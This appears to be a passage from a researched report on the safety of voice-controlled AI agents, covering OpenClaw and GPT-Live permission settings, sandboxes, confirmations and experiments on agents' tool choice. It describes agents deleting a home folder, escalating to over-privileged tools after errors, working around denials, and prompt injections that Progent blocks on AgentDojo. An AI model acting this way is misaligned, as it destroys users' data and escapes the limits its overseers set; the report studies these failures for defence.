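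In both modes the text goes to the active web chat session, or to the main session if none is active. The documentation for these modes lists no tool limits specific to speech, so a misheard sentence can trigger any tool that a typed one could in the same session. An owner can restrict a session's tools, but the protection then depends on which session is active when somebody speaks. OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide, describes a more dependable arrangement in which the owner ties each wake word to a particular agent or session. One wake word could then always reach an agent that has no shell.

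### Commands run without approval by default

By default, OpenClaw runs a command as soon as the model requests it. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool* documentation, sandboxing is also off by default, so the command runs directly on the owner's computer. Elsewhere the documentation calls this "YOLO mode".

OpenClaw's security guidance describes this choice as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", on the assumption that each installation serves one trusted operator. This is reasonable for typed messages from the owner's own account, since a prompt before every command would make long tasks tedious, but it is less suited to a microphone. Sending a chat message requires logging in, whereas wake-word speech can come from a guest, a child or a film. Trusting the operator also doesn't help when speech recognition turns the operator's "temp" into "team".

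An owner who wants more control can choose among the modes in OpenClaw's *Permission modes*. The last column of this table is inferred from how each mode works.

| Mode | What OpenClaw does with a command | After a misheard request |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Refuses it | No command runs |
| `allowlist` | Runs it if it matches the owner's list, otherwise refuses | The wrong command runs only if it matches the list |
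| `ask` | Runs it if it matches the list, otherwise asks a person | The person can stop it, if they read it carefully |
| `auto` | Runs it if it matches the list, otherwise usually asks a second language model | The second model may stop it, but sees the same wrong transcript |
| `full` (default) | Runs it | The wrong command runs |

In `auto` mode, the second model reviews each command. It receives part of the conversation, evaluates whether the command serves the user's request, and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". It can allow only low-risk or medium-risk commands, and a person decides if the review fails or takes too long. Such a reviewer would have had a good chance of stopping the Claude Code deletion, because nobody had asked to empty the home folder. Mishearing is harder to catch. If the transcript wrongly reads "Clear the team folder", a command that clears that folder matches the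 request the reviewer receives, though the reviewer might still withhold approval because of the amount of data involved.

`ask` is the better mode for catching a wrong word because a person knows what they meant to say. OpenClaw shows the request in its own app or as buttons in a chat, so the confirmation doesn't pass through the microphone. The Amazon Echo's confirmation did in 2018. If OpenClaw can't reach a screen to request approval, it refuses the command by default. It also ties the approval to the exact command, so a command that changes afterwards does not run.

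Approval only works if the person understands what they are approving. In the Claude Code accident, the dangerous part was two characters at the end of a line that otherwise looked right. The user who lost the C: drive wrote that Antigravity had often asked for permission during months of trouble-free work, which "conditions the user to click" the approval button.

Owners can also set limits for a whole session. In a read-only session, OpenClaw leaves out the tools that change files and refuses all shell commands. The security guidance provides a hardened starting configuration that denies the agent both the shell and the file tools, and advises owners to begin with "the smallest access that still works". This advice closely matches the principle of least privilege, but owners have to apply it themselves because the agent has far more access by default.

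### Three policies for phone calls

According to OpenClaw's *Voice call plugin*, incoming phone calls are off until the owner enables them. The owner then chooses between two ways of handling the audio. In the "realtime" option, a speech-to-speech model from Google or OpenAI talks to the caller.

That voice model has no shell. OpenClaw's *Voice call realtime and streaming* describes two built-in tools, one that ends the call and one, `openclaw_agent_consult`, that passes a question to the regular OpenClaw agent and returns the answer. The second tool can do whatever the agent behind it can do, and the owner sets that with one of three policies:

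- "safe-read-only" limits the agent to six tools, which read files, search the web, fetch web pages, search X, search the agent's memory and retrieve items from it.
- "owner" gives the agent its normal tools, including the shell unless the owner has restricted it elsewhere.
- "none" takes the consult tool away, so the voice model can't reach the agent at all. Any custom tools that the owner has given the voice model stay in place.

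A separate setting changes the voice model's instructions about when to consult the agent, for example before every substantive answer. Because it changes only those instructions, it cannot replace a tool policy.

The guide does not state which of the three policies applies if the owner doesn't choose one. It can't be "none", because the consult tool is available by default. The guide's examples for Google's voice model set "safe-read-only" explicitly, while its OpenAI example leaves the setting out. An owner who copies the OpenAI example should add the "safe-read-only" line rather than rely on the default.

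Suppose the owner calls from a car and says "Clear the temp folder". The voice model mishears "temp" as "team" and passes the request to the agent, if it can. The results in this table follow from the documented settings, but nobody has published a test of them.

| How the request arrives | What the agent can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call, "none" | Nothing, since the request never reaches it | The folder survives |
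| Call, "safe-read-only" | Read the files in the folder | The folder survives |
| Call, "owner", commands in `ask` mode | Request approval for a delete command | The folder survives unless someone approves the request |
| Call, "owner", commands in the default mode | Delete the folder at once | The folder is gone |
| Desktop wake word, default settings | Delete the folder at once | The folder is gone |

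In the last two rows, a good model may well look inside the folder first, notice current work and ask whether the owner is sure, but the default settings don't require it. Even in the `ask` row, a delete command that already matches the owner's list runs without a prompt.

"Safe-read-only" has a small advantage over "none" here. The agent can reply that it can't clear the team folder, so the owner hears "team" and learns of the mistake. With "none", the voice model may say only that it can't help with files.

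The three policies control only the consult tool, which the plugin's other way of handling calls doesn't use. In those calls, a recogniser transcribes the caller's speech and OpenClaw's agent composes the reply. An owner who prefers transcription has to restrict the agent itself. The plugin makes this easier by letting each phone number have its own agent, so the family's number could go to an agent with a few narrow tools while the owner keeps a more capable one for typed work.

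### What a read-only agent can give away

A misheard request under "safe-read-only" can't delete anything, but it can make the agent read the wrong thing aloud. Such a disclosure can't be undone, as with the recording that the Echo sent in 2018.

Private information can leak without an attacker. A caller who asks for the letter from Anna may instead hear the one from Hannah, read over the car's loudspeaker in front of passengers. OpenClaw can also place calls. If it calls a restaurant, whoever answers talks to the voice model, and a routine question about the booking could lead the model to consult an agent that can read the owner's files. A well-behaved model would give only the name and time, but the policy itself applies equally to the owner and to whoever answers the phone.

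An owner can restrict incoming calls to listed numbers, but OpenClaw describes this as a "low-assurance caller-ID screen", because the number that arrives with a call doesn't prove who owns the line. Someone who faked the owner's number would have the same six tools as the owner. By default, calls from the same number also share a conversation memory, so an impostor might be able to ask what the owner discussed last time. The owner can prevent this by setting each call to start without memory of earlier ones.

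How much the agent can reveal depends on which files it can open. "Safe-read-only" restricts the tools by name and doesn't specify folders. The hardened configuration confines the file tools to the agent's workspace folder, which suggests they can otherwise reach files outside it. Those files may include tax returns and medical letters. OpenClaw's own folder holds transcripts of earlier sessions and, for some chat services, login credentials.

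Some of the six tools also send information out. A web search passes its query to another company, and fetching a page contacts whoever runs the site. If a misheard request led the agent to search for a phrase from a private document, the search company would receive that phrase. A fetched page can also contain a prompt injection, which couldn't make this agent delete files but might influence what it reads and where it looks next.

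Even under "none", the voice model could reveal private information. An optional setting, off by default, copies selected workspace files into the voice model's instructions at the start of a call so that it can answer in the agent's style. One of the files in the guide's example is `USER.md`, which, judging by its name, describes the owner. The voice model could repeat anything in these files without consulting the agent.

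For most owners, "safe-read-only" is still much safer than "owner". If a reading tool opens the wrong file, it reveals part of that file to whoever is on the line. A shell command can do everything the reading tools can, and a wrong one can also erase the whole home folder. But a tool that only reads out one day's calendar would answer many of the questions people ask by phone, and a misheard request could not make it open other files, such as a tax return.

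### Why a list of commands is weaker than a list of tools

OpenClaw's `allowlist` mode looks like a compromise between a shell and a fixed set of tools. The owner lists the programs that the agent may run, and the system refuses everything else, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an entry names a program or its location on disk, and every command in a chain must match an entry.

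The trouble is that an entry normally permits a program, and a program can do many different things. Take one that deletes files, and a home folder with 30 items in it. The program can delete any selection of them, which makes

$$2^{30} - 1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$$

possible deletions, and a single entry permits them all. The `clear_temp()` tool from earlier permits one. If the developer in the Claude Code accident had put the delete program on such a list, the fatal command would have passed, because it used the same program for the home folder as for the three project folders.

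An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing one without restriction comes close to allowing everything. Some programs with an ordinary purpose, such as searching or editing text, can also start other programs, and an owner may allow one without knowing this. OpenClaw warns against putting interpreters on its separate list of "safe" programs, and its built-in security check flags several risky entries. A stricter setting, off by default, requires a review or explicit approval when an interpreter receives code directly on the command line.

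A misheard request is unlikely to lead to such a route by chance. However, if the list blocks one program, the agent may try another that is on the list to finish the task. OpenClaw's developers seem to expect this, since in `auto` mode, when the reviewer denies a command, they tell the agent to find a safer alternative or ask the user "rather than work around the denial".

Combining the list with other restrictions can protect less than an owner expects. An agent denied its file-writing tool can still change files through the shell because, according to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, the tool policy filters by name and not by side effects. If the owner turns on an option for skills, which are add-ons that teach the agent new jobs, OpenClaw also permits the programs those skills refer to, even if the owner never added them to the list.

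OpenClaw recommends a sandbox or a separate machine to enforce limits regardless of which program a command uses. Some voice-controlled coding agents also take this approach. Docker says its product would have confined the Claude Code deletion to the project folder, which the developer could have restored from another copy. The product would have helped Davidov much less, because the agent needed access to the files on the desktop to organise them.

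An owner can narrow an entry by adding a pattern for its arguments. The documentation's example allows the Python interpreter to run only one named script. If the script does a single fixed job, the entry works much like a narrow tool, and a misheard word can at worst run that script at the wrong time. But if the list also contains an entry for Python without a pattern, OpenClaw falls back to that entry whenever the arguments don't match, and the agent can run any Python script.

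## GPT-Live: a voice model that hands work to a general agent

OpenClaw's phone plugin puts a voice model without a shell in front of an agent that may have one. OpenAI now uses a similar division in its voice products. Its GPT-Live models hold the conversation and pass harder work to a second model or agent, which does the reasoning and calls the tools. OpenAI brought this design to ChatGPT in July 2026 and opened it in September to outside developers, who decide what the second model or agent can do.

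### A conversation and a backend

GPT-Live is full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI's earlier voice models waited for silence, so a short pause could end the turn too early. This should happen less often with GPT-Live, but it can still hand over a request before the speaker has finished.

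OpenAI calls the handover "delegation" and calls the part that receives the work the "backend". If a caller asks where an order is, GPT-Live keeps talking while the backend looks it up, then reports the answer. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the audio and the delegated work run on separate paths so that a slow tool cannot hold up the speech. This separation also means the conversation may have moved on by the time a tool acts.

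### Who runs the tools

A developer chooses between two delegation modes at the start of each session. In Responses delegation, OpenAI runs a backend model of the developer's choice and gives it the conversation so far. In client delegation, the developer's application runs the backend, which can be any model, agent or ordinary program. The application chooses what conversation history the backend receives and can check or redact the answer before GPT-Live speaks it.

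In both modes, OpenAI makes the application responsible for permissions and confirmations, but the points where the application can step in differ. With Responses delegation, OpenAI runs its hosted tools, such as web search, automatically, so the developer controls them mainly by choosing whether to attach them. Custom functions run in the application, so it can refuse a call. With client delegation, the developer is responsible for the whole backend, including every check. If the application simply forwards the request to an agent that runs its own tools, the limits have to be built into that agent.

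In Responses delegation, OpenAI supports tools ranging from a single function to a shell. The last column is inferred from what each tool does.

| Tool attached to the backend | Where it runs | What a misheard request could affect |
|---|---|---|
| One custom function, such as `book_table` | The developer's application | One booking |
| Web search or file search | OpenAI's servers | What the caller hears |
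| Hosted shell | A container, usually on OpenAI's servers | Files in the container |
| Tools from another service, over MCP | That service | Whatever the service permits |
| Computer use, which clicks and types in a graphical interface | A computer that the application controls | Anything within reach of the mouse and keyboard |
| Local shell | A machine that the application controls | Anything the user account may change |

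The developer, not the voice model, therefore determines which tools the agent can use. With the same GPT-Live model and the same recognition errors, a misheard request could at worst book the wrong table in one product but erase a disk in another. GPT-Live's first place on the Tau3 tests doesn't show which kind of product a buyer has.

A developer can also change the tools during a call. A booking line could start with a lookup function and add a cancellation function only after the caller has logged in. The `tool_choice` setting can forbid tool calls, let the backend decide whether to make one, or require one. Requiring a tool call is risky with an open microphone, because if GPT-Live delegates a remark that the caller made to someone else in the room, the backend must still call a tool.

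### Codex behind a read-only sandbox

With the September release, OpenAI published a short sample that connects GPT-Live to Codex, its coding agent. Three settings determine what Codex can do:

```
workingDirectory: "./repo"
sandboxMode: "read-only"
approvalPolicy: "never"
```

Suppose a programmer asks aloud where a project stores its passwords. GPT-Live delegates the question, and the application passes the conversation to Codex with an instruction to use the project folder to answer the latest question in two short spoken sentences. Codex looks through the files and writes an answer, which the application sends to GPT-Live to say aloud.

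The approval setting `never` makes the agent safer here because it is paired with the `read-only` sandbox, although it looks as reckless as OpenClaw's default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that with these two settings Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. If it did ask, somebody could say yes by mistake and let it change files. If the developer replaced `read-only` with `danger-full-access` but kept `never`, Codex could run any command without asking.

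Home Assistant limits damage by giving the agent narrow tools. Here, the developer keeps a general agent, which can decide for itself how to search a project, and limits what its environment lets it change. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the read-only profile as one that "keeps local command execution read-only", so the profile restricts the effects of commands rather than the names of programs, which OpenClaw's `allowlist` mode restricts. In a read-only sandbox, the operating system blocks any program that tries to delete a file.

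The sample does less to limit what Codex reveals. It sends Codex's answer to GPT-Live unchecked, so if a file contains a password, GPT-Live may read it aloud to everyone in the room. `workingDirectory` sets where Codex starts, and the `read-only` setting restricts changes, but neither clearly stops Codex from reading files elsewhere on the machine. To limit this, a developer can use a stricter permission profile or put only the necessary files where the agent runs. OpenAI recommends client delegation for developers who need to redact results, but they have to write the redaction code themselves.

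### A read-only folder, a container or the user's own machine

An agent that can only read files is of limited use to someone who wants a bug fixed, but a disposable container lets it change a copy of the project. In the cloud, Codex works in an isolated container that OpenAI manages and that cannot access the user's computer. The container can use the internet and secrets such as passwords during setup, but OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, cuts the internet connection before the agent starts work. If Codex then clears the wrong folder, the real project is unaffected unless someone accepts the changes. A reviewer would have a reasonable chance of noticing that a whole folder was missing.

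A container on the user's own computer gives this protection only to files that exist only inside it. Developers often connect the real project folder to the container to avoid copying their work back, and a deletion inside the container then removes the real files. OpenAI also warns that if Codex has full access inside such a container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including the user's Codex login.

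Codex can also work directly on the user's machine. For projects under version control, OpenAI recommends `workspace-write`, which lets Codex edit files and run commands within a chosen folder, the workspace, without asking. Codex needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. If the "temp" and "team" folders are both in the workspace, the sandbox lets Codex clear either one. The project's `.git` folder, which normally holds earlier versions of the files, stays read-only. The user can therefore restore anything saved there before the mistake, but would lose any changes not saved there.

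The configuration that OpenAI published for its own use of Codex does not permit full access, but it makes all of `~/development` writable, where a programmer might keep dozens of projects. Such a large workspace saves many approval prompts, but it also means that a clean-up of the wrong folder could affect any of those projects.

The middle column below assumes that the speaker said "Clear the temp folder", but the agent received "Clear the team folder" and tried to obey. These results follow from the settings, and nobody has published a test of them.

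| Where the agent works | What happens to the team folder | What else the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only folder, no approvals | Nothing | Answer questions |
| Disposable container with a copy | The copy loses its files | Edit and test, subject to review |
| Own machine, `workspace-write` | It loses its files if it is in the workspace, otherwise Codex asks | Edit and test in place |
| Own machine, full access | It loses its files | Nearly anything the user can do |

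Sandboxes protect files much better than they protect the outside world. If the agent can reach a booking service from its container, it makes real bookings, and deleting the container doesn't cancel them. The same is true of messages and payments. Codex requires approval for an outside tool that its author has labelled as destructive. This is stronger than Home Assistant's use of such labels as advice to the model, but it still relies on the author to apply the label. For a booking, a narrow function with a limited range of dates and a confirmation is better protection. A developer can also combine the two methods by putting the general agent in a container and letting it reach the outside world only through a few narrow functions.

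### The backend may not get what the voice model heard

In client delegation, the event that announces a new task contains an identifier and a time but none of the caller's words. The application has to work out the request from the transcript, and OpenAI warns that transcripts may contain mistakes and that a fragment is not a complete turn. Uberti and Malkani describe the same difficulty inside ChatGPT, where the newest message's text, timing and speaker can all change as more speech arrives. ChatGPT can correct that message on the screen, but a deletion that began from it is much harder to correct.

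GPT-Live works from the audio, while the backend may work from a transcript of it, so a mismatch is possible that couldn't occur in a simple cascade. GPT-Live could hear "temp" correctly and reply "I'll clear the temp folder" while the transcript has "team". The speaker would hear the right word and have no reason to object. Such mismatches may be rare, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often they occur, but a spoken reply is weak evidence of what the backend is about to do.

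OpenAI suggests prompting the backend to expect mistakes and later corrections, and to ask about unclear details instead of guessing. That should help with a garbled sentence, but it won't help much with "Clear the team folder", which reads clearly even if it was misheard. A better confirmation would take its wording from the pending tool call and appear on a screen, for example "Delete 214 files in team?" GPT-Live is less suitable for asking this question because it paraphrases text an application gives it to speak. OpenAI advises developers who need exact wording to control the playback themselves.

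The application can let the caller type order numbers and similar details. OpenAI recommends sending typed values straight to the backend so that it has the exact text. This would avoid many of the failed logins in τ-Voice, but the caller would need a screen and a free hand.

### "Thursday, not Friday"

People often correct themselves after the work has begun. OpenAI uses the phrase "Thursday, not Friday" to show why an application needs the history of a conversation, since the words mean nothing without the request before them. The timings in this example are invented:

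| Time | What the caller says | What the application does | State of the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | "Book me in for Friday at two" | Records version 1 of the request | No appointment |
| 1 s | | Sends the Friday booking | No appointment yet |
| 2 s | "Thursday, not Friday" | Records version 2 and marks version 1 as outdated | Unknown |
| 3 s | | Receives "Friday confirmed" | Friday booked |

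If the correction had come half a second after the request, the application could have changed the date. After two seconds it is too late, because the booking service already has the Friday request. OpenAI advises developers to use the new date and ignore results from the outdated request. This keeps GPT-Live from announcing the Friday appointment, but it doesn't cancel it. If the application then booked Thursday without cancelling Friday, the caller would have two appointments but be told about only one.

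The application therefore also has to cancel Friday, and OpenAI tells developers to confirm that a cancellation succeeded before GPT-Live reports it. The application should normally book Thursday before cancelling Friday, so that the caller isn't left without a booking if Thursday is full. If no reply arrives about the Friday booking, the application has to check the calendar, because the booking may have succeeded even though the reply was lost. OpenAI recommends giving each action its own identifier and each changed request a version number, so that the application can tell these cases apart.

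Interrupting GPT-Live doesn't help either, because the backend keeps working unless the application cancels the task, and OpenAI leaves that decision to the application. If the application instructs GPT-Live to stop talking about a request, work already under way still continues. A caller who shouts "stop" may silence the voice within a fraction of a second. This may be worse than no response, since the caller could reasonably assume that the action has stopped too.

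A user can cancel a mistaken booking, but saying "the temp folder, not the team folder" doesn't help if the shell has already emptied the team folder. A developer could delay every destructive command by a few seconds to leave time for corrections, but this would slow the agent slightly and help only speakers who notice the mistake in time. Running commands in a container with a copy of the files protects the originals even if the correction comes an hour later.

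### ChatGPT Voice on the desktop

OpenAI brought this arrangement to the desktop on 23 July 2026, when it added ChatGPT Voice to its macOS and Windows app. Users can speak to start tasks, check progress and coordinate several agents in one conversation, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business*. The agents belong either to Codex or to Work, which produces documents and handles other long tasks. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced by Android Authority, invited users to "control your computer" by voice. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT desktop app with GPT Voice for talking through work* reports that the feature also works with local files, plugins and Computer Use, which operates other apps.

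Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*, reports that users start ChatGPT Voice with a button or a keyboard shortcut, so speech from a film is unlikely to wake it. Overheard talk is still a problem once a conversation is open. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* warns that the assistant may respond when people are speaking to one another.

Speech doesn't get a special set of permissions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* states that Voice uses the tools and permissions of whichever part of the app the user has selected. For work on the user's own computer, OpenAI's *权限*, a guide to the permission modes, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. This table combines that mode with the separate rules for Computer Use and for a plugin that sends messages through Apple's Messages app:

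| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Edit files or run routine commands in the workspace | None |
| Use the internet or go beyond the workspace | Required |
| Operate another app through Computer Use | Required for each app, unless the user has chosen "Always allow" |
| Send a message through Apple Messages | Required by default, for both the text and the recipients |
| Operate a terminal app, or approve a system security prompt, through Computer Use | Not possible |

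Unlike the Amazon Echo's question in 2018, the rule for Apple Messages covers the content as well as the recipient. The block on terminal apps in the last row resembles the limits on speech in Windows Vista, but it is deliberate. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that Codex can't automate terminal apps because doing so could bypass its security policies. Codex can still run commands through its own shell, inside the sandbox.

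A misheard word can do the most damage under the table's first row, because the agent can delete files in the workspace without asking. "Auto-review" mode doesn't prevent this, since it sends only requests for extra access to a reviewing agent and lets actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review. "Full access" removes both the sandbox boundary and the prompts, and the user has to enable it in the settings before it appears in the menu. OpenAI warns that it significantly increases the risk of data loss.

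Someone who directs several agents by voice should also check the mode of each one. Users can ask Voice to steer work in other threads, and file edits and shell commands follow the settings of the thread they run in. If one thread has full access, a misheard instruction could presumably do more damage there than in the thread where the conversation began.

On the web and on phones, users have to approve actions with on-screen controls, and OpenAI's help pages state that "Spoken approval is not supported". The voice model, which may have misheard the request, therefore doesn't also have to interpret the approval. OpenAI states the rule only for these platforms, so it isn't clear whether the desktop app would accept a spoken "yes".

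On-screen approval also doesn't fit well with how OpenAI presents the product. Forlini quotes OpenAI's example of an agent that checks a calendar, searches an inbox and prepares notes "while you make coffee". A user in the kitchen can't read an approval prompt on a computer at their desk, although a paired phone can show some prompts. They also can't see the text of the conversation, where they might notice a wrong word. Dictation is safer for an instruction that names a file to delete, because the user can correct the text before sending it.

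## Experiments on narrow tools and general ones

People who talk to a coding agent want it to do things that no developer planned for, and a fixed set of tools rules many of them out. Researchers and companies have tested how much agents gain from general tools such as a shell, and how often agents use a more powerful tool than the task needs. Nearly all of these experiments used typed requests, which agents can't mishear, so the results are a better guide to the benefits of a shell than to its risks in a voice agent.

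### What agents gain from code and shells

Most tool calls have a fixed form, like `set_timer(minutes=15)`, and the model makes them one at a time. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let models write short Python programs instead, a method they called CodeAct. A program can pass the result of one tool to another and repeat a step for every item on a list, so the model doesn't have to make a new call each time.

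They compared the methods on 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools, in areas such as finance and travel planning. The best of the 17 models, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks by writing code, 53.7% by writing calls as plain text and 52.4% by writing them in JSON, a structured format common in tool calls. It also took about two fewer turns per task when it wrote code. None of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the tasks with any method.

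These models are long out of date, and the gap may have changed since. They had the same hand-made tools whichever method they used, so code probably helped because it let them combine calls, not because it gave them access to more of the computer. On a separate test that needed only one call per request, the same version of GPT-4 did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). Many spoken requests, such as setting a timer, need only one call.

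Code can also make an agent cheaper to run. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described agents connected to hundreds or thousands of tools. The model normally reads every tool's description before it starts work, but an agent that writes code can look up only the tools it needs. In Anthropic's example, this cuts what the model has to process from 150,000 tokens (the short chunks in which models handle text) to 2,000. The code can also move a long document from one service to another without the model copying it out. Anthropic sells models that do this kind of work, and its evidence is a worked example, not a test of how many tasks agents complete. It also warns that code written by a model needs a secure sandbox and monitoring, which direct tool calls do not require.

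Vercel, which sells web hosting and software for building agents, tried a shell in an internal agent called d0. Employees ask d0 questions about company data, and it writes database queries in SQL, a standard query language. According to Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, d0 originally had 17 specialised tools for jobs such as searching the data catalogue and checking a query's syntax. The team replaced them with a shell and one tool that runs SQL, then compared the two versions on five queries:

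| | 17 specialised tools | Shell and SQL tool |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 s | 77.4 s |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

Five queries are too few to show that the new version succeeds more often. An agent that answers nine queries in ten correctly would miss at least one of five about 41% of the time. The saving in time is more convincing, although one query that took the old version 724 seconds accounts for much of it. Vercel also reports that this query took 100 steps, which is inconsistent with an average of 12 steps over five queries unless the average excludes that query.

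The new d0 could do little damage with its shell, which ran in a sandbox containing files that describe the company's data. Vercel elsewhere describes d0 as querying the data through a read-only schema. The experiment supports giving an agent a general tool within tight limits, but not a shell with an owner's full rights. The team also deleted `ClarifyIntent`, a tool that, judging by its name, dealt with unclear requests, and a voice agent would need something to replace it.

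The shell initially did worse in a comparison by Goyal (2026), *Testing if "bash is all you need"*. Goyal's company, Braintrust, sells software for testing AI. The agents in the comparison answered questions about a collection of bug reports and proposed code changes. For example, they were asked how many open reports mentioned security.

| Tools | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 100% | $0.51 | 45 s |
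| Shell | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 s |
| Searching and reading files | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 s |

Part of the shell's poor result came from faults in the test. Some commands timed out because they had to inspect 68,000 files, and five of the expected answers needed correcting. The gap narrowed considerably after Braintrust and Vercel fixed these problems. An agent with both a shell and SQL was the most reliable because it checked its query results against the files, but it used roughly twice as many tokens as SQL alone.

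On this evidence, a general tool helps with exploratory work, while a tool suited to the data does better on well-defined questions. However, SQL is also fairly general. It can delete a table as well as count its rows, unless the database account is read-only.

Vercel cut its tools partly because too many of them confuse a model, and Home Assistant's developers gave a similar reason for choosing their smallest interface. But Home Assistant's tools accept only a small range of commands, whereas Vercel's shorter list accepts far more than its original 17 tools did. If a short list is what improves accuracy, a developer can get that benefit without giving the model a shell.

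### When a weaker tool would do

An agent that has both narrow and general tools won't always choose a narrow one. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools have limited powers and three have broader ones. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the agent could use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the company database.

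The first call to each limited tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The broader tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which it used a broader tool before trying every limited one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The problem was much more common after failed calls. GPT-5.2 began with a broader tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one limited tool and in another 35 after trying two.

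In SpeechGym, a misheard name or digit typically made the tool call fail. An agent with only narrow tools can then retry, ask the user or give up, but one that also has an administrator's tool may use it to get past the error. If the agent has misheard an order number, a tool that skips the usual checks could change a stranger's order. The errors in ToolPrivBench were temporary faults, not wrong values, so agents could turn to such a tool more or less often after a mishearing than they did in that benchmark.

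Yang and colleagues first tried an existing method of safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In another model, use of these tools fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. These results are not very surprising, because a request to correct the date on an article is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse it.

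Next they added an instruction to use the least powerful tool that could do the job and to retry before switching to a stronger one. This helped, but less after calls began to fail. Training worked better. The model first studied examples of careful tool choice, then practised in simulated scenarios, where it received the full reward for finishing with limited tools and a penalty for using a broader tool too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests.

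That is a large improvement, but the trained model still used excessive power in more than a quarter of the scenarios. The training scenarios also followed the same design as the test, including the first-call errors, so the gain might be smaller with real tools.

### Labelling powerful tools

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried an easier remedy. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Some runs added a note to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10", some included Yang and colleagues' instruction to prefer weaker tools, and some did both.

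These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most:

| What the model received | Used a broader tool too early | Used a broader tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone halved the rate in the first column but hardly changed the others. In one scenario, the model with neither aid tried one limited tool, got an error and switched to a broader tool. With the notes, it tried all three limited tools once and then switched to the same broader tool. With both aids, it retried the first limited tool, which worked. The original measure counts only the first of these runs as a failure, even though retrying would have worked in the second as well.

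Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether any extra note would have this effect. Notes about each tool's response time did not reduce early use of broader tools in any model, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 they increased it by 12.1 percentage points. The privilege notes still helped two small models when the experimenters replaced 30% of the privilege values with random numbers, so the notes need not be perfect.

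Some models gained more from the instruction alone than from both aids together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished without a broader tool in 11.9% of scenarios with neither aid, 30.0% with the instruction and 20.0% with both. Its scores were low mostly because it was cautious, usually trying each limited tool once, then reporting the errors and stopping. ToolPrivBench counts that as an unfinished task, but after a misheard order number it would be a good outcome, because the caller would hear that something was wrong.

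Home Assistant's `destructive` label works similarly when it only informs the model. The experiment suggests that such labels make a model more likely to try milder tools first but don't reliably keep it from using drastic ones. They also help only if a milder tool can do the same job.

### Permissions that change with each request

A fixed set of tools has to cover everything the agent might need to do, so it includes more than most requests require. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent needs only two tools, both read-only, but if it logs in with a common type of access token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open. Asking the user to approve each action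 is a weak alternative. The paper cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

Several systems therefore work out what each request needs and block everything else, checking more than the names of tools. By contrast, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of popular software for building agents, found that it let developers limit which tools an agent had but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

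*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of rules about tools and their arguments. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, the first rule lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else. If the email contains a request to post a summary on Slack, the model then proposes rules that permit this too.

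A separate program then compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that $P'$ allows nothing that $P$ did not. Any other change needs approval. A hidden instruction in a later email might persuade the model to propose a rule for forwarding the whole inbox, but the comparison would detect the extra permission. Ordinary code checks every call against the current rules and refuses calls that match none of them.

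Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a test in which hidden instructions try to divert agents that handle email, banking and travel. On a second test, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed their legitimate tasks at a high rate. The researchers assumed a user who approved every request for wider permissions, so the gain doesn't depend on careful approval. The rules that the model wrote before reading any outside material were enough to reduce the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

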